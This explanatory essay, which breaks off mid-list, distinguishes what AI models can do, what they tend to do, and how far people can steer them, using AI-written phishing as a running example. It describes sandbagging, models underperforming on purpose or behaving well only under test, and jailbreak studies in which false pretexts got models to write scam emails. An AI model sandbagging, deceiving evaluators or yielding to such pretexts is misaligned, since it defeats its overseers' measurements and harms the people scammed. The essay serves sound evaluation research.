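# Why knowing what an AI model can do differs from controlling what it will do

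## Background: how language models are trained, tested and released

In AI safety research, a model's capabilities are the things it can do, its behaviour is what it does in use, and its steerability is how well people can change that behaviour. Researchers measure these in different ways, and often know a lot about one but little about the others. The distinction matters most for large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can debug software, summarise a medical paper and draft a fraudulent email, and its developers programmed none of these abilities by hand.

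A phishing email imitates a trusted sender, such as a bank, to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. A model may be able to write an effective phishing email but refuse when someone asks for one. Both the ability and the refusal come from training, though mostly from different stages of it.

### Training

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right continuation becomes a little more likely each time. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work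 of more than 100 independent experts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. The pretraining data is so large that it almost certainly includes bank notices, sales copy and security bulletins that reprint real scams, so a base model that predicts this text well can also write a phishing email. Developers don't have to teach that skill separately, and at this stage they haven't yet trained the model to refuse.

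Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, a stage they call post-training. They may begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from people, who compare replies and pick the ones they prefer. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data platforms to make these comparisons and to attack its models in search of weaknesses. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the score can come from a program instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a developer's account of a new model and its safety tests, describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Neither kind of score exactly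 measures what the developer wants, because raters can prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and a checking program can pass code that doesn't do the job.

A model learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training, when developers include such requests in the training material and reward the model for declining them. This makes it unlikely to write a phishing email when asked, but it may well still have the knowledge to write one.

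### From model to product

Once training is over, people direct a model by giving it text. The user's message is a prompt. The company that runs the product usually puts a system prompt ahead of it, with standing instructions such as a role to play or topics to avoid. Neither changes the weights, so a company can change how its assistant behaves in a minute by rewriting the system prompt. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in a study of models that manage an inbox and must decide what to do with phishing emails. Under the worst system prompts, which the researchers had optimised to cause failures, the models failed more than 97% of the time. People in controlled simulations fall for roughly 9% to 20% of phishing attempts. Because the prompts were designed to cause failures, the 97% figure doesn't show how often the models would fail in ordinary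 use.

Replies also depend partly on chance. The network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the most probable tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so refusal is expressed as a percentage of replies.

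Suppose the phishing model refuses a certain request 98% of the time. It will almost certainly refuse someone who sends the request once. But if they send it 50 times and each reply is an independent draw, the chance of getting at least one phishing email is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra by giving an attacker a limited number of attempts and passing the model only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

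Products increasingly let a model act as well as talk. An agent is a model inside software that carries out its commands. The model writes an instruction to search the web or run a program, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent with a mailbox could research a target, write a phishing email and send it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automated much of this process, although their software followed a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent would choose its own. The software looked up each email address on the web, had a language model condense the results into a profile of the person, and had another model write an email to fit the profile, at a cost of about $0.03 per email. An agent can take harmful actions and still end with a polite message,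 so OpenAI's agent tests score the model's actions as well as its final reply.

Developers release models to the public as part of systems, which combine one or more models with an interface, tools and filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. A system can behave very differently from the model inside it. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic added extra classifiers to Fable 5, the version for general release, to detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a different model (Claude Opus 4.8, at launch) answers instead and the app notifies the user, so the answer doesn't show what Fable 5's own model could have done. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download the model, retrain it and run it without the filters.

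### What the tests record

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Researchers use "evaluation" more broadly, to mean gathering evidence about some property of a model and drawing a conclusion from it. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, draws its main distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

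In a capability evaluation, the testers want the model to succeed. They instruct it to do the task, give it what it needs, and record how well it does. For phishing, the natural measure is whether people click the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. Fully automated AI emails got clicks from 54%, the same rate as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. Emails from a human working with the AI got 56%, but the groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful.

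Czybik and colleagues found no such parity in a field experiment on some 7,700 people at a university. In their study, 10.0% clicked on emails personalised by AI, 24.2% on emails personalised by humans, and 3.9% on generic ones. The study is far larger, but it modelled an attacker with modest resources, who used open models on local machines, five search results per person and no elaborate prompts. The researchers regard their AI figure as a lower bound. The participants and emails also differed, so the studies don't contradict each other. Still, readers of a capability score need to know how hard the testers tried. CeSIA describes dangerous-capability tests as giving upper bounds on risk, which is true only if the testers got close to the best the model could do.

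In this kind of test, a model that refuses a task scores zero regardless of its skill. Anthropic therefore did part of its testing on biological and chemical weapons with a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which lacked the harmlessness safeguards. The company expected this version to have broadly the same dangerous capabilities as the finished model, though it had not compared the two directly. On a small fraction of tasks, even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming.

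In a behaviour evaluation, testers count how often a model behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. They need a set of situations, a rule for judging each reply (often applied by another language model using written criteria), and enough replies to count. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) gave each of six models 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people, and had a seventh model judge whether each reply complied. A phishing email with a disclaimer about educational purposes counted as compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The requests came in four styles, and each of the other models complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one style. Each style had only ten requests, so 70% means seven emails, and the large differences between models are more informative than any single figure.

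Heiding and Lermen also sent phishing emails written by various models to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked on at least one. DeepSeek's model was among those that complied readily with requests for such emails, but none of its 40 emails got a click. Claude was among the least compliant, and one of its 22 emails got a click. These numbers are too small to rank the models by how well they deceive people, but they show that how readily a model writes a phishing email and how well the email works are separate measurements.

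A measured rate of behaviour also depends on the situations tested. OpenAI builds its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also runs these tests without the filters used in the finished product. The results therefore do not show how often ChatGPT misbehaves in ordinary use, and are probably far from the true rate.

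The last task is to change the refusal, which a developer may want to strengthen and an attacker wants to remove. The tester applies an intervention, such as a reworded prompt or more training, and compares the replies before and after. Heiding and Lermen's experiment included a simple version of this. Some requests were plain and others added a false pretext, so any gap in compliance shows how much wording alone affects a model's replies. Side effects also matter, because a model that refused every request containing the word "phishing" would be useless to someone writing a bank's fraud warnings. OpenAI therefore tracks how often GPT-6 Astra refuses legitimate requests as well as how safely it handles harmful ones, and reports an improvement over earlier models on both.

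### How researchers came to separate the questions

By 2022, developers had found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data and parameters (the model's individual weights). In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that specific abilities did not improve as regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day.

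Ganguli and colleagues also reported that toxic language increased with model size and that the same prompt could produce varied and unexpected replies. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had given GPT-3 extra training for role-play, but players could still get it to discuss any subject they liked. The paper treated all these findings as examples of unpredictability, though in hindsight the arithmetic result concerns capability, the toxicity concerns behaviour, and the game concerns whether people can hold a model to a purpose.

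A year later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, drew the distinction more clearly. It proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to. It counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, so the phishing refusal would count as alignment too. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Under this rule, finding such capabilities is enough reason to take precautions, and a developer who wants to deploy the model anyway needs strong evidence about its behaviour and strong controls against misuse.

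Shevlane and colleagues expected that evidence to be the harder kind to get, because the model has to behave well across a wide range of settings. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. One working phishing email proves that a model can write one, but a thousand refusals do not prove that it will refuse a request worded in a way nobody has tried. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

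This scheme had no separate category for steerability. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers who train a model to pass the tests may get behaviour that is good only on the surface, which raises the question of whether an intervention worked as intended. CeSIA adds control evaluations to the tests of capability and propensity. These test whether monitoring and containment would hold against a model that tried to defeat them, so a developer could do very well on them and still be unable to adjust the model's behaviour.

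There are three questions to ask about the phishing model. The first is whether it can write a phishing email that works when someone skilled sets it to the task. The second is how often it will write one for the people who actually use it. If that is too often, the third is whether anyone can lower the rate, by how much, and whether doing so would make something else worse.

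## Capability: what it means and how far it can be forecast

Someone who claims that a model can write a working phishing email may have seen it do so once, seen a benchmark score, or got it to work only with an elaborate prompt. These grounds don't all support the same claim. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that helps distinguish them: a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They leave open whether a language model really tries to do anything, and give "tried" a technical meaning that a tester can check from the model's outputs.

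### What counts as trying

On a simpler definition that leaves out trying, a model can do X if it reliably gets X right in some conditions. The conditions are whatever a tester can vary without changing the weights, such as the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers work with something like this definition. They object that a model can get the right answer without doing X. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct but the model hasn't done the addition.

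Real tests go wrong in the same way. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by taking shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorised most of a published set of questions about cause and effect, so its score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

A model can do X if, under some set of conditions and across a range of test questions, its output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model is trying to do X. Testers check what the model is trying to do by making small changes to the question. The output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to X and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should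 change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to say "57" gives the same answer to both sums, so it isn't adding. A model that answers 56 to both wordings, and 57 when 23 becomes 24, is attempting to add even though its answers are wrong.

These checks suit tasks with one right answer. Two phishing emails from the same prompt will differ by chance, so a tester would have to compare some feature, such as which bank each imitates. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some skills, such as translation, any change to the input may matter to the task. They also accept that outputs alone may not show what a model is doing, so researchers may have to look inside the network.

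Their test procedure discards every output that isn't an attempt and computes the success rate on the rest. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 requests for phishing emails. The model refuses 180 and writes 20 emails, 18 of which are good enough to work. The raw success rate is 9%, but the success rate among attempts, which is the relevant measure of capability, is 90%. That rate is based on only 20 attempts, though, and those may have been the easier requests.

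### Refusal, sandbagging and rare prompts

Under this definition, an ordinary refusal doesn't count against a model's capability, because a refusal isn't an attempt. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks, and hardly affects how well it does them when it tries. Their evidence is that this training changes the weights little compared with pretraining, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it. An external filter that blocked every phishing email would remove the ability from the product, but not from the model.

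A model whose refusal training worked perfectly is a harder case. It would not attempt a phishing email under any prompt, so nobody could observe what happens when it tries. Harding and Sharadin concede that most people would say the model had lost the ability, while their definition might imply that it still has it. They suggest adding a requirement from the philosophy of human action, that a model can do something only if an action that would achieve it is practically available to the model. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model has a real probability of producing it. The case is hypothetical for now, and in practice testers would struggle to tell a perfect refusal from one that nobody has yet found a way around.

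Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. A sandbagging model still has the capability, because it would do the task properly under some conditions, but the two checks may not reveal this. Suppose a model deliberately adds numbers wrongly, in the way a weaker model might. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so they pass as honest attempts and the tester records that the model lacks the ability.

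Testers therefore need other evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped to establish that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in the capabilities it had measured. The AI review is informative only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's answers.

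Extra training is another way to check whether a model has a skill. If the model's score on a task jumps after a short round of training, it probably had most of the skill already, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it from scratch. Harding and Sharadin count this as indirect evidence because training, strictly speaking, produces a new model. They suggest that the amount of computation needed to bring out a skill could measure how hard it is to reach.

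A skill that appears under only one rare prompt still counts as a capability, since the definition requires only that the skill appear under some set of conditions, however unusual. The prompt must not contain the solution, because copying would then explain the output better than doing the task does, and the checks should expose this. Asking a model to reason step by step now seems ordinary, but it was once a discovery, and it improved results on many tasks. Changing how the software splits text into tokens improved results on a set of abstract puzzles. Harding and Sharadin think the models already had these skills and researchers had found better ways to draw them out.

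Researchers use the term elicitation for bringing out a model's best performance through any combination of prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Worked examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Models also respond differently to the same prompt, so Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the prompt that suits it best. HELM, a well-known evaluation framework, instead deliberately used the same prompts for every model.

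Reliable success under one fair prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but failure shows only that the conditions tried so far didn't work. For this reason, Czybik and colleagues regarded the click rate on their AI-written phishing emails as a lower bound.

### Measuring ability on a scale

A yes-or-no definition can't rank models or track progress over time. For that, researchers borrow a formula from educational testing, where it belongs to a family of methods called item response theory:

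P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination a sets how sharply the probability of success changes with the gap between them. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is 0, so a model has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

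Take a model with θ = 2 and a task with difficulty b = 1 and a = 1.5. The chance of success is σ(1.5), or about 82%. If the difficulty rises to 3, the chance falls to σ(−1.5), or 18%. If the difficulty stays at 1 but a doubles to 3, the chance is σ(3), or 95%.

Testers have to estimate θ, a and b. They collect passes and failures from many models on many tasks and find the values that make those results most probable. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a number on it means little until someone ties it to particular tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Readers can compare that rate with the rate in other periods, but they can't tell from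 it alone what models have learned to do.

In this formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but a model can have too much of a trait such as caution, so propensities need a curve that falls on both sides. The formula also has no term for refusal. If the model in the example declined 40% of the time, its success rate on the first task would drop from 82% to 49%. A tester who mistook the refusals for a lack of skill would estimate θ at 0.97 instead of 2. Testers can avoid this error by removing refusals from the data or by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

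### From prediction loss to task performance

A language model's loss is the easiest thing to forecast about it. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^(loss), which is 2 in this example.

A scaling law relates loss to the resources that go into training. One common form is

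L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The constants k and α come from fitting the curve to a series of smaller training runs. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the removable part of the loss, kC^(−α), by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Each tenfold increase thus removes about 11% of what is left. A developer can extend the curve to a training run that it hasn't yet paid for, provided it keeps to the same kind of data and the same method. A better method changes the constants.

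Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But loss averages over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given task. Even on the relevant tokens, steady improvement on single steps can produce a sudden rise in finished tasks. If a task takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 98% it finishes 82%. This effect may account for part of the jump in three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues reported between two sizes of GPT-3. Forecasters would therefore still have to work out which skills a model will have, even if they knew next year's loss exactly.

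Post-training further weakens the relationship between loss and capability. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report that summarises Kaplan's article.

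### Time horizons

METR measures capability by the tasks a model finishes. Its original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people skilled in the relevant field typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such tasks in far less than 27 hours.

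To find the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the time where nobody has completed a task. Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. By March 2026 the set held about 230 tasks, which took people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) turns the results into a horizon with this formula:

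P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is the ability formula with different letters. Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Ability is log h and difficulty is log t, so each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount to its difficulty. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while an ordinary item response model would estimate it from the AI results.

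A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, but the same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, that is about 1.2 hours, a tenth as long. METR's March results for Claude Opus 4.6 were similar: 12 hours for 50% success and roughly one hour for 80%.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimated horizon. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the same model's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

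Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of any rapid growth in time horizons across that range is therefore due to the scale rather than to improvement in the models.

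### Extrapolating the trend

METR's latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continues for six months, the horizon in May 2027 will be 27 × 2^(6/3.6), or about 86 hours, which is about two working weeks for a person.

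The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. As a rough check, the horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At that slower pace, the forecast for May 2027 is 73 hours. The check is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. METR also skips some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the trend includes only those it has had the capacity to measure.

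Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with those errors included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but on an exponential trend a constant error only moves the date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a forecaster who has every horizon wrong by that much will be about four months early or late. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it could make the doubling time wrong. METR's human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, for example, which would cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for it.

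Long horizons are also hard to measure in practice. In March the longest task in METR's set took a person less than 30 hours. A model with an 86-hour horizon would pass most of those tasks, and METR could learn little from the remaining failures about how it does on a two-week project. To measure that horizon well, METR would need much longer tasks, and probably people willing to spend weeks completing them while being timed.

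### Where forecasts have failed

Forecasters have made large errors even over one or two years. METR's original paper found in March 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour time horizon would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours that METR then measured. A researcher who followed the field closely, and who is now at METR, made forecasts for 2026 on January 14 of that year. The following month, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* described the forecasts about software engineering as already looking "much too conservative".

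One reason is that the trend changed. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three, including METR's horizon. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast. A forecaster who carefully extended the older line would still have been wrong, because nothing in the earlier data showed that a new training method was coming.

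Even loss, the most predictable of these quantities, has departed from its earlier trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Over the next nine months, the old trend would have given a fall of 0.017, while the new one gives 0.117. A standard scaling law predicts that the yearly falls should instead get smaller, because when computation grows at a constant rate, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier training runs has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

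The cause is still in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the web forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If so, the steep slope is partly catch-up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

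Measured capability didn't start improving faster when loss did. METR researchers reported in December that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break in the trend at that point, according to Techkoll. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves. Whether or not this hypothesis is right, the mismatch is a problem for anyone who forecasts capability from loss. Such forecasts would have underestimated OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 and predicted an acceleration in 2026 that the indices don't show. The problem is somewhat urgent because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on safety limits based partly on loss.

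Raw benchmark scores can also mislead, because steady growth in ability can produce a sudden rise in the score. For example, the best model's score on a new set of very hard mathematics problems could go from 5% to 98% in fourteen months, even if ability grew steadily.

If all the problems are equally difficult, the ability formula gives a(θ − b) as −2.94 at a score of 5% and 3.89 at 98%. Rising that much in 14 months requires a gain of about 0.49 a month. At this rate the score would be 12% after two months, and a forecaster who drew a straight line through 5% and 12% would expect 54% after 14 months. Forecasters can make the same underestimate on any test with a minimum and maximum score, because scores can stay low for a long time while ability grows, then rise through most of the range within a few months. A score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so forecasters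 then need a harder test.

### What a capability forecast leaves open

A complete capability forecast specifies the models, the date, the kind of task, the help the model will get, the success rate and the margin of error. A forecast based on METR's trend might be that in May 2027 the best public model, with good prompts and tools, will complete half of the software tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people about 86 hours, with a plausible range of 40 to 170 hours. Even if this forecast turns out to be exactly right, nobody could use it to predict whether the model will accept a particular task from a particular user, stay within the user's limits, or admit when it fails. METR's testers direct the model at each task, so their results can't show which tasks it would choose to take on in ordinary use.

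Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring how often a model attempts a task separately from how often its attempts succeed. The chance that a request produces a working phishing email is the chance that the model attempts one, multiplied by the chance that an attempt works. A capability forecast covers only the second of these. If the success rate doubles from 45% to 90% between one model and the next, while better refusal training cuts attempts from 2% of requests to 0.1%, working phishing emails fall from 9 per 1,000 requests to 0.9. If attempts instead rise to 4% of requests, working emails quadruple to 36 per 1,000, though the capability forecast is the same in both cases.

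## Behaviour: what a model tends to do and how far that can be forecast

The number of phishing emails a model writes depends on both the model and its users. Suppose a model complies with 1% of plain requests for a phishing email and 20% of requests that come with a false pretext, such as a staff training exercise. On a general-purpose chatbot, 100,000 messages might include 50 plain requests and 10 with a pretext, and the model would write 2.5 phishing emails on average. On a service popular with scammers, 100,000 messages might include 50 plain requests and 500 with a pretext, and the same model would write 100.5 on average, about 40 times as many.

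The 1% and the 20% describe the model's propensity, its tendency to act in a certain way when it could act otherwise. The 2.5 and the 100.5 are behaviour rates, which count how often something happens in a stated set of situations. The mix of situations that a model meets in real use is its deployment distribution. These fit together in a simple sum:

behaviour rate = Σ (share of situations of type s) × (chance of the behaviour in s)

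Behavioural predictability is how closely the forecast rate of a behaviour matches its actual rate after release. It is separate from how often the behaviour occurs. A model that misleads users in a steady 200 of every 100,000 replies behaves badly but predictably, while a much rarer fault can surprise the developer.

How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situations chosen for measuring it. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in reply to 5.7% of the hate prompts in OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of tests built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. In ordinary ChatGPT use, it did so in 39 of every 100,000 replies, a rate nearly 150 times lower, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

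### Measuring a propensity

The ability formula doesn't suit a trait such as caution, which a model can have too much of. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to such traits by giving each task an ideal band on the trait's scale. A model is likely to succeed if its level of the trait falls inside that band.

One example is a question about risk. The model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is slightly too risk-averse will take the certain $10, but only a very reckless one will prefer the 1% chance of $500. Positive numbers on the scale mean risk aversion and negative numbers mean risk seeking. The ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

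For a model at level θ, the chance of choosing correctly is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, r is half its width, and σ is the same function as before. The first factor is the ability formula with l as the difficulty, and it drops towards zero when the model has too little of the trait. The second is its mirror image and drops when the model has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however wide the band is.

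The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the researchers' starting slope. The added term makes the curve steeper for narrow bands and is close to zero for very wide ones. The adjustment keeps the chance of success close to one half at the edges of the band.

For the risk question, r is 2. With a = 1, the slope a′ is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the divisor is σ(3.30)², or 0.93.

- At θ = −1, the middle of the band, both factors equal σ(3.30), so the chance of success is 1.
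- At θ = 1, the upper limit, the factors are 0.999 and 0.5, which gives 0.54.
- At θ = 3, the factors are almost 1 and 0.036, which gives 0.04.

A model at θ = 3 nearly always gets the question wrong, even if it can work out the average payoffs. If a task has no upper limit, the second factor equals 1, which leaves the ordinary ability formula, so researchers can use one framework for both kinds of trait.

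To place models on the scale, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect the trait and not a lack of skill. They then found the θ that made each model's answers most probable. With no instructions about risk, GPT-4o had a θ of −1.34 and Llama 3.2, one of Meta's open models, had a θ of −2.79. From these values, the formula gives GPT-4o a 99% chance of getting the risk question right and Llama 3.2 a 63% chance.

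These estimates depend on the bands, which a language model assigned using written criteria. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 traits and checked how well such judgements agree. One model wrote 8,376 questions, each to fit a particular band, and another model judged the band from the question and the criteria alone. The intended and judged bands matched at both limits for 30.5% of the questions, and were within one level at both limits for 83.2%. One level can make a large difference, since raising the upper limit of the risk question from 1 to 2 would raise the chance of success for a model at θ = 1 from 54% to 85%.

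Propensities also help a little in predicting which questions a model will get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with 12 models on six existing benchmarks, including questions from law school and college admission tests. They trained one set of predictors on how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and another on those demands plus the question's bands for three propensities. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

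On benchmarks held out from the predictor's training, adding propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. This means the predictor put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Exam questions leave little room for a model's behaviour to vary, so the benefit may be larger elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, but haven't tested this.

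Even if a developer knew the exact value of θ for every trait, it would still need to know what situations users will put the model in to predict how often the model will misbehave.

### Replaying real conversations

Forecasters can often predict a model's capabilities by extending the trend from past models, but rates of behaviour may not follow a trend. Across four successive OpenAI models released over about seven months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content in ChatGPT went from 11 per 100,000 replies to 38, then 18, then 39.

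OpenAI therefore bases its forecasts on the new model itself, once it is nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
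2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model checks each reply for every behaviour on the researchers' list, using fixed criteria. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate, and the researchers freeze it.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

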